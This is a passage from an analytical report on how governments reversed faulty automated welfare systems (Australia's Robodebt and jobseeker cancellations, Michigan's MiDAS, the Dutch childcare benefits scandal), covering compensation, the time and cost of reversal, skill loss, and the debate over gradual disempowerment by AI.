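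The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that 46 per cent of these people were First Nations Australians, compared with 16 per cent of everyone using the employment service. Nearly a quarter had a recorded difficulty, such as mental illness or homelessness, that an official would have needed to consider.

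The figure of 964 people covers only one fault. According to ACOSS (2025), the welfare charities' council, DEWR paused several more penalties in March 2025 because of legal and operational failures affecting over 10,000 people. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that estimated more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. That analysis concerns a different power, to cancel payments when a suspended jobseeker did not get back in touch within four weeks. The Ombudsman knew of concerns about that power but did not investigate it, so the 300,000 figure is much less certain.

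The Ombudsman blamed poor consultation for the original error. DEWR had developed the 2022 amendment without adequately involving its own operational staff or Services Australia, which makes the payments. Neither agency's quality checks detected that the software no longer matched the law. After DEWR found the problem, it took too long to pause the cancellations, and another 45 people automatically lost their payments after the pause began. DEWR staff first told the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, almost five months after the pause.

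The 2022 act also required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for using technology in employment services. More than three years later, the Ombudsman found that this had not been done. DEWR did not consult the public on a draft until September 2026.

By December 2025 DEWR and Services Australia had repaid 604 people a total of about A$873,000, an average of A$1,445. Four weeks on the lowest jobseeker rate quoted by the Ombudsman came to A$1,430, so most people probably got back little more than the benefit they had lost. DEWR recommended no immediate compensation for about a third of the 964. The Ombudsman called its approach unfair because people had to find old records to claim more, even though the agencies had made the mistake. In October 2026 DEWR began inviting claims from the people who seemed most likely to be eligible based on its own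 data.

Two of the paused powers returned on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. DEWR can again suspend someone's payment for refusing a job, and cancel the payment of someone who does not reconnect within four weeks. The Guardian had examined the second power. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups said the rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in the year before the pause. The groups sit on DEWR's advisory group for the framework and complained that DEWR had not answered their questions.

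DEWR expects to restore the remaining penalties in early 2027, including the cancellations that started the affair. Its head, Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of those decisions. DEWR says it tested the system before restarting the first two powers, which is an improvement on 2022. But it should have finished the Digital Protections Framework before restarting them.

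### Income apportionment

Income apportionment was Centrelink's older practice of spreading pay evenly when it was unclear which fortnight a person had earned it in. It was much less crude than Robodebt because it used actual payslips and spread the money over one pay period rather than up to a year.

Apportionment could still create a false debt. The simplified benefit used earlier pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 in one benefit fortnight and nothing in the next, but the payslip covers half of each. Her income in the first fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$750, so she loses the full A$500. In the second fortnight she is entitled to the full amount. Apportionment assigns A$800 of income to each fortnight and reduces her benefit by 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$350 each time. The total reduction is A$700 instead of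 A$500, which creates a false overpayment of A$200.

When earnings are smaller, the error can favour the recipient. If she had earned A$600, the correct reduction would be A$250, but apportionment would take off only A$100 in each of the two fortnights, leaving her A$50 better off.

The method may have affected 5.5 million debts. In its case for a new law, published by the Office of Impact Analysis (2025), the government said that people had fully repaid 97 per cent of these debts and that their average age was 19 years. It also said that only a manual review could show which debts were wrong, and that this would take thousands of officials many years. That is believable, because at one and a half to four and a half hours per debt, as in the earlier sample of old debts, 2,000 officials would need about two and a half to seven years.

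The government considered six options, including waiving all the debts or recalculating them, according to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025). It chose to validate the past calculations retrospectively and set up a payment scheme, and Parliament passed the law in late 2025. The law covers calculations back to July 1991, but the payment scheme covers only debts for periods from 20 September 2003 onwards, so people get nothing for older debts.

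People have to apply for the payment, separately for each debt. The closing date is 29 January 2027, with another year for people in special circumstances. TasCOSS's *Australian Government* lists the amounts:

| Size of debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full amount of the debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

The A$600 ministers announced is therefore the maximum, and someone with an average debt of A$800 gets A$200. If the woman in the example had earned A$1,600 in the same way in ten pay periods, she would have repaid A$2,000 she never owed and could now claim A$400. Anyone who accepts the money gives up the right to take legal action, and any unpaid debt remains.

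Mascarenhas, a government member of parliament, argued in the speech *Strengthening Australia's social safety net* that officials had acted in good faith and relied on real payroll records. Most of the errors were probably small, and some helped the recipient. Reopening debts that people repaid decades ago could also distress them for little gain.

The Parliament of Australia's digest of the bill was more critical, finding that the government had not clearly justified changing the law retrospectively. National Legal Aid (2025) had campaigned for the debts to be waived, though it welcomed the government's package. Waiving only the unpaid debts would have been fairly cheap. They made up three per cent of the 5.5 million debts, or 165,000, worth A$132 million at the average size, though unpaid debts may be larger than average. But this would not have helped people who had already paid.

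The precedent is also a concern, because if parliament makes an unlawful calculation lawful once correcting it becomes too expensive, a department has less reason to check its methods early.

On balance, validation was defensible, but the payment scheme was too restrictive. If half of the 5.5 million debts led to a payment of A$200, the cost would be A$550 million. The government's whole package, including other measures, was A$300 million (Gallagher and Plibersek, 2025, *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system*), so the government seems to have expected that most people would not apply. It should at least have paid current recipients automatically and let anyone who still had their payslips ask for a proper recalculation without giving up the standard payment.

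The best protection against a repeat is the rule, in force since December 2020, that wages count when the employer pays them. With this rule, the government changed the legal test to fit the records that agencies and employers keep.

### Michigan after MiDAS

Michigan also reduced the damage a false accusation could do. At the end of 2017, its legislature sharply cut the fraud penalty, which had been four times the overpayment.

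Legislators had less success getting the software audited. In 2021 more than 30 of them sponsored a bill to have an independent expert examine MiDAS's source code and algorithms, but it died in committee, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). One of the companies behind MiDAS said six other states used its unemployment software. Those states may not have used it to make automatic fraud findings, but an audit could still have been useful beyond Michigan.

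A related fault then appeared in the recovery of pandemic benefits. Claimants sued the unemployment agency in 2022, arguing that it had taken money from them before their appeals were decided. The agency had promised in 2017 to wait for appeals in fraud cases, but many of the pandemic overpayments involved no fraud, which left those claimants exposed to much the same harm. The court ordered a halt to collection, and the state later settled.

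### The Netherlands: milder recovery and five years without intensive checks

The Dutch reforms dealt more directly with the rule that had done most of the harm. Besides the proportionate calculation introduced in 2019, parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. The clause lets the office depart from the ordinary rules when they would be unreasonably harsh. Parents who disagree with the office can go to court, where judges no longer treat full recovery as the only lawful outcome.

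In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. Registration has been mostly voluntary. Parents could have learned from such a register that a risk model existed, and perhaps that it used nationality. The register would probably not have covered the FSV blacklist or the all-or-nothing rule, since neither was an algorithm. The Data Protection Authority has stronger powers, and fined the tax administration over the use of nationality and the blacklist.

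The benefits office stopped its intensive checks on claims in 2020 and restarted them in phases from 2025. In between, it still settled each year's advances against people's final incomes, but that comparison would not reveal a parent who claimed for childcare that never took place, or who hid a partner living in the same home. An official usually has to ask for documents or look at the household to find such cases.

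The government gives no figure for the money it lost to fraud or error in those five years. The office paid out about €20.7 billion in 2024, so each 1 per cent paid to people who were not entitled to it would be about €207 million a year. Nobody knows whether the true share was well below 1 per cent or several times higher.

The real losses were undetected fraud, the deterrent effect of a possible check, and any early warning to honest parents who were building up a debt by mistake. The old enforcement target of €25 million a year, or €125 million over five years, is a poor measure of these losses. Much of what the office recovered before 2020 came from families who were entitled to the benefit but were missing a receipt, and giving up that revenue was part of the remedy.

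The office could have kept some of this by checking a random sample. Random selection needs no risk score and gives every parent the same chance of a check. By checking 1,000 files a year, the office could have estimated an error rate of around 5 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points. Officials would still have had to treat parents fairly during the check, but they would have known how large the problem was.

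### Which safeguards bind an agency

A safeguard is binding if someone outside the agency can enforce it. Several of these reforms meet that test, but others depend on the agency's cooperation.

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: wages count when the employer pays them | Recipients, on appeal | Strong, because it removes the need to estimate |
| Australia: *Amato* declaration against averaging | Recipients, on appeal | Fairly strong, but limited to one method |
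| Netherlands: proportionate recovery | Parents, in court | Strong |
| Michigan: right to damages under *Bauserman* | People whose property the state took unfairly | Strong, but available only after the harm |
| Australia: Digital Protections Framework | Nobody, in practice | Weak, despite being a legal duty |
| Australia: Ombudsman's recommendations | Nobody directly | Depends on goodwill and publicity |
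| Netherlands: algorithm register | Mostly the agencies themselves | Depends on goodwill |

Even a strong right helps only people who know that something has gone wrong. Jobseekers could appeal against cancellations throughout the 27 months of unlawful decisions, but a letter saying that their payment had stopped would not tell them that no official had considered their circumstances. An Ombudsman can find that out by demanding internal records but cannot order the agency to stop, so an Ombudsman's findings are most useful when a court or parliament acts on them.

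The Digital Protections Framework failed because the department could breach its legal duty and keep cancelling payments. Parliament could have avoided this by making automated cancellations invalid until the framework was in force. A jobseeker could then have had a cancellation set aside just by showing that the framework did not exist, and the department would have had a strong reason to finish the framework.

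## Measuring how reversible the delegation was

A government can say that it has reversed an automated system when all it has done is switch off the software. Four intervals give a fuller picture:

- from the first warning to the halt, where a warning means that someone told the agency its method might be wrong or unlawful;
- from the halt until the agency has undone the wrong decisions;
- from the halt until victims have received their compensation;
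- from the halt to normal operation, when the agency is again doing the system's work lawfully and on its usual scale.

The table gives each interval in months.

| Case | Warning to halt | Halt to decisions undone | Halt to compensation paid | Halt to normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 60 | Unfinished: 94% of refunds paid at 12 | Unfinished: court approval at 79 | New income rule at 13; no clear date for full checks |
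| MiDAS auto-adjudication | Under 6 | About 24 | 101 to court approval, payment due at 103 | About 23, when the Investigations Division opened |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 120 | Unfinished: 99.5% of assessments done at 72 | Unfinished at 81 | Unfinished: intensive checks restarting from about 60 |
| Australian jobseeker cancellations | No clear date | Unfinished: 604 of 964 people repaid at 17 | Unfinished: claims invited at 27 | Unfinished: due at about 30 |

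The Dutch figures start from December 2019, when the all-or-nothing rule ended, because that rule caused most of the harm. Michigan's first interval is probably too short, since the earliest dated warning is a lawsuit.

No government was quick at every stage. Michigan stopped its system soonest but took more than eight years to compensate people. Australia ignored warnings for five years, then refunded most of the money within a year.

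The Dutch welfare risk scores seem much easier to reverse. SyRI ended 22 months after the summons, and Rotterdam suspended its model within a few months of the audit. But there is no sign that anyone reviewed the investigations those scores had led to. The student finance agency DUO repaid students after its biased checks, so a government can undo the results of a risk score if it wants to.

### Time in use and time to undo

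Dividing the time a reversal took by the time the system was in use shows which lasted longer. Michigan's auto-adjudication ran for 23 months, and the settlement received final approval 101 months after the system stopped, a ratio of 4.4. Robodebt ran for about 53 months, and its second settlement was approved 79 months after it stopped, a ratio of 1.5. That ratio will reach at least 1.9 by mid-2028, when people with individual assessments start to get their money.

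The Dutch rule lasted about ten years. If the government finishes compensating parents by the end of 2027, as planned, the ratio will be 0.8. If compensation continued at its September 2026 pace, the ratio would be nearly 1.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the Dutch reversal was the easiest. Some of the work, such as a court case, takes about as long whether the system ran for two years or ten. Suppose that every reversal needs F months of such work, plus k months for each month of use, T. Then

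ratio = k + F ÷ T

If F is 60 months, it adds 2.6 to the ratio for a system that ran for 23 months, but only 0.5 for one that ran for 120 months. The ratio therefore makes short-lived systems look worse.

It also reflects how hard a government fights claims. In Michigan, 86 of the 101 months had passed before the two sides announced a settlement, and the state had spent much of that time arguing that people had sued too late or could not claim damages. Correcting the decisions was much faster than agreeing on what the victims were owed. Michigan undid the fraud findings in about 24 months, roughly as long as it had taken to make them. Australia refunded 94 per cent of the Robodebt money in less than a quarter of the time the scheme had run.

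### What the reversals cost

Australia's two settlements cost up to A$660.5 million, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the cost of the Royal Commission at A$30 million. The total of up to A$690.5 million is equivalent to 92 cents for every dollar of the A$751 million the government took, and it had to refund that money as well. The total is about 15 per cent of the A$4.7 billion in savings that governments had promised, but 1.7 times the A$406 million the scheme delivered.

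Reversing Robodebt cost more than these sums, which leave out the agency's own staff. The Royal Commission's total of A$971 million includes staff, but it does not separate the cost of running the scheme from the cost of ending it. The total covers "implementing, administering, suspending and winding back the scheme", according to a passage read out in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

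Michigan's US$20 million settlement was less than half the US$47 million price of MiDAS. The settlement cannot be compared with everything the agency took, because it left out most victims, or with a savings target, because the state does not seem to have set one. A reversal can also be cheap because it pays people little. More than half of those paid from Robodebt's first settlement got less than A$300, according to Money magazine, and a quarter got less than A$50.

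The Dutch recovery is by far the most expensive. The Ministerie van Financiën progress report gives a budget of €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028, after a temporary cut of €0.3 billion for spending postponed from 2025. The extra enforcement was supposed to bring in €25 million a year, and at that rate it would have taken about 450 years to cover the cost of the recovery. Much of the money is for things other than repaying what the benefits office took from parents, such as payments to their children, but the government would not be making those payments if the office had treated the families properly.

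Delay increases what the Dutch state pays. Each parent's compensation includes €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted, counted until UHT, the recovery agency, issues its decision on the full assessment. A three-year wait for that decision adds €3,000 to a parent's calculated compensation, but she receives the extra only if her total exceeds the flat €30,000. Most payments that follow a full assessment also carry statutory interest because they are late.

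### How to test for hysteresis

Hysteresis means that a system fails to return to its earlier state after the cause of the change is removed. Suppose an office decides 95 per cent of cases correctly, hands the work to software for five years, and then takes it back, but now decides only 80 per cent correctly. If accuracy stays at 80 per cent until someone makes a special effort to raise it, the office shows hysteresis. If accuracy climbs back to 95 per cent over three years, the recovery is slow but there is no hysteresis.

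*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this distinction mathematically. In its model, people's capacity to cope without AI has two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with a threshold between them. Suppose the high level is 100 and the threshold is 40. If a period of AI use lowers capacity to 50, capacity recovers once the AI is removed, but if it lowers capacity to 30, capacity keeps falling to zero even without the AI. The organisation then has to rebuild the skill through apprenticeships, protected practice or retraining.

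*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is more pessimistic about how long rebuilding takes. In its model, human capability H runs from 0 to 1, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and they learn at the rate

α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D)

where α sets the speed of learning. Someone with no skill left learns at a rate of only 0.01α even after the AI has gone, so the paper puts recovery at around 100 ÷ α. If α is 1 per year, that is a century. But learning speeds up as skill returns. If people delegate nothing and no other force slows them down, the same formula takes them from zero to half of full capability in about 4.6 years.

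Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures what happened to officials in a real agency. Their distinction between slow and failed recovery is still useful for the welfare cases, where recovery differed across decision authority, staffing, enforcement, trust and people's lives.

Officials regained full decision authority, at least formally. Michigan's staff have had to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, and Australian officers can no longer treat averaged income as proof. Governments have since delegated other decisions to software, but these are new choices rather than failures to reverse the old ones. Even UHT was preparing to automate some of its decisions on statutory interest, according to the Ministerie van Financiën.

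UHT took years to recruit and train enough staff, and Texas had the same trouble after it lost its experienced caseworkers. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023) reports that the director appointed in October 2021 was the agency's eleventh in 11 years. This turnover must have made rebuilding harder, but it began before MiDAS, so the software cannot be its only cause.

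Enforcement fell sharply and later resumed. Michigan's fraud penalties had almost disappeared by 2018 but again totaled millions of dollars by 2023. The Dutch benefits office began restarting its intensive checks after five years. Neither should return to its old level, because much of the old enforcement was against people who had done nothing wrong.

Lasting damage to trust is likely but hard to prove. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists six kinds of residue that a withdrawn system can leave in an institution: lost legitimacy, unresolved responsibility, lost skill, corrupted data, altered procedures and continuing disadvantage for the people it harmed. His Dutch evidence for lost legitimacy is the cabinet's resignation in January 2021, which shows how serious the scandal was then but not whether people trust the government less today. By January 2026, 20,632 parents had signed up for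 subsidised legal help with their claims. That may reflect distrust, or just how complicated the claims had become. To test for hysteresis, researchers would need surveys of the victims' trust from before the affair, when nobody knew who the victims would be.

The effects that persisted after the systems were halted are clearest in people's lives. The Royal Commission described Robodebt's effects as "continuing" in 2023, almost four years after the halt. The Dutch scheme for bereaved relatives covers 541 parents who have died. By the end of 2025, 1,656 affected families living in 45 other countries had registered for help, and 185 had moved back to the Netherlands with the state's support. Some of these families will have emigrated for other reasons, and some may prefer to stay where they are. Some housing associations will restore a returning parent's lost years on the waiting list, which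 repairs a small part of the damage.

### The systems missing from the sample

These cases are a biased sample, because a faulty system is included only if someone detected the fault, a government stopped the system and somebody wrote about it. Suppose there are 200 faulty systems. People detect the fault in 100 of them, governments stop 50 of those, and researchers find records of 40 of the 50. All 40 systems in the researchers' sample were stopped, even though governments stopped only a quarter of the faulty systems.

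Faults in income apportionment in Australia and low earners' benefits in Austria lasted for many years before anyone established that they were unlawful. The errors were small for most people, so few had reason to complain. Australia then made its old calculations lawful instead of correcting them. A faulty practice can therefore be discovered and ended without the government ever undoing the decisions.

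The sample also leaves out easy reversals. An agency that drops a bad system after a few months may leave no public record, and including such cases would make reversal look quicker. Frimpong gives a private-sector example, an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon dropped it when it could not reliably correct the bias. The company published no review, so outsiders don't know whether three years of the tool's ratings changed how its recruiters judged people.

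The cases can therefore show that reversal is possible and which parts of it take longest. They cannot show how often governments manage it.

### Could a loss of human influence become permanent?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the institutions that govern them, even if no AI system seizes power. States stay responsive partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and staff government offices, and those people can object or refuse. If AI does this work, the state depends less on its citizens and has less reason to look after them. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers.

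Kulveit and colleagues expect competition and the promise of cheaper administration to push governments to replace officials, who can be questioned, with AI systems too complex for anyone to review without more AI. They answer the usual objection, that other institutions would intervene, by arguing that the same pressures would act on those institutions too, and that companies profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. At some point people would no longer be able to reverse the change.

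Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. New technology has also provoked strikes, political movements and sabotage in the past, and he expects AI to do the same. The welfare cases partly support him. Robodebt and MiDAS harmed many people, who complained, organised and sued, and the governments eventually gave way. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that AI surveillance and policing could make it ineffective. Jedlička acknowledges this argument but still thinks they give conflict too little attention.

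Other parts of the record support the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The promise of savings led officials to hide legal advice. People on benefits, who pay relatively little tax and have little political power, waited years for anyone to act on their complaints. The theory predicts this delay, though ordinary prejudice against welfare recipients would explain it equally well.

Complaint channels can also protect a bad system. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where an institution appears to take objections seriously and uses that appearance to justify delegating more. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt had a similar effect, because ministers could cite it against their critics even though it did not address whether the scheme was legal.

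The cases also suggest that Kulveit and colleagues trust human officials too much. Australian staff averaged people's income by hand in the scheme's first year, and Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves. Some raised concerns internally, but their superiors overruled or ignored them. Human officials do little to protect the public if they have to follow a bad rule and cannot stop it.

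Help from outside the agency did work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that delegation stays accountable only if the people affected, those who act for them, and professional communities keep enough ability between them to question it. Robodebt met that condition. Recipients recognised that their debts were wrong, a law professor explained why averaging was unlawful, and the Solicitor-General could confirm it. In the Netherlands, journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions until ministers reconsidered.

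None of those people depended on the software they were criticising, and the software was simple enough to explain on one page. The cases are therefore good evidence that a government can take back one narrow task while people still run the courts, the press and parliament. They provide very little evidence about the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI does much of the work in all of these institutions at once.

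### Would modern AI be easier or harder to replace?

Modern AI is probably easier to replace than MiDAS was. Kulveit and colleagues point out that developers can retrain or modify an AI system much faster than people can learn a new skill. Michigan's agency waited more than 18 months for one programming change. An agency whose system follows written instructions might change a rule in days, though it would still have to test the result. AI could also help agencies undo old decisions faster. For example, a language model could probably have done much of the six-month search for Australia's averaged debts.

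The opposite view is based on cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) shows that once AI is cheaper than a person, after allowing for its risks, an organisation that minimises costs will not go back to the person unless something else changes. People might become more skilled, the AI might prove riskier, the law might intervene, or the cost of switching might matter.

Whether an agency returns to human decisions depends largely on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a human decision costs A$200 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while a software decision costs A$20 and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If each mistake costs the agency A$1,000, the average cost is 200 + 50 = A$250 for a human decision and 20 + 300 = A$320 for a software decision, so using people is cheaper. If the victims pay for mistakes, the agency compares only A$200 with A$20 and keeps the software. During Robodebt,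 recipients bore most of the cost of mistakes until lawsuits made the government pay. As AI becomes cheaper and more accurate, courts or parliaments would need a stronger reason to force a return to human decisions.

Lost skills could also become a bigger obstacle to reversal. *Policy myopia* proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise costs so much that no institution would choose it. The paper does not specify where that threshold lies. None of the welfare agencies clearly crossed one, but they had automated only a few steps in a process that people still understood. An agency that used AI for all its casework for 20 years would have few staff left who had ever decided a case.

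Modern AI could also make bulk cancellation harder. Australia could cancel as a group the debts it had calculated by averaging income, because they all had the same fault. An AI system that weighs each person's circumstances differently may make thousands of unrelated mistakes that can't be found with a single rule. The agency would then have to cancel everything the system had decided, including the correct decisions, or review each case, and it may no longer have the staff to do that.

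Modern AI will probably be easier to replace with another AI system and harder to replace with people. A new system could quickly correct a specific fault, but it would not restore the agency's ability to work without AI.
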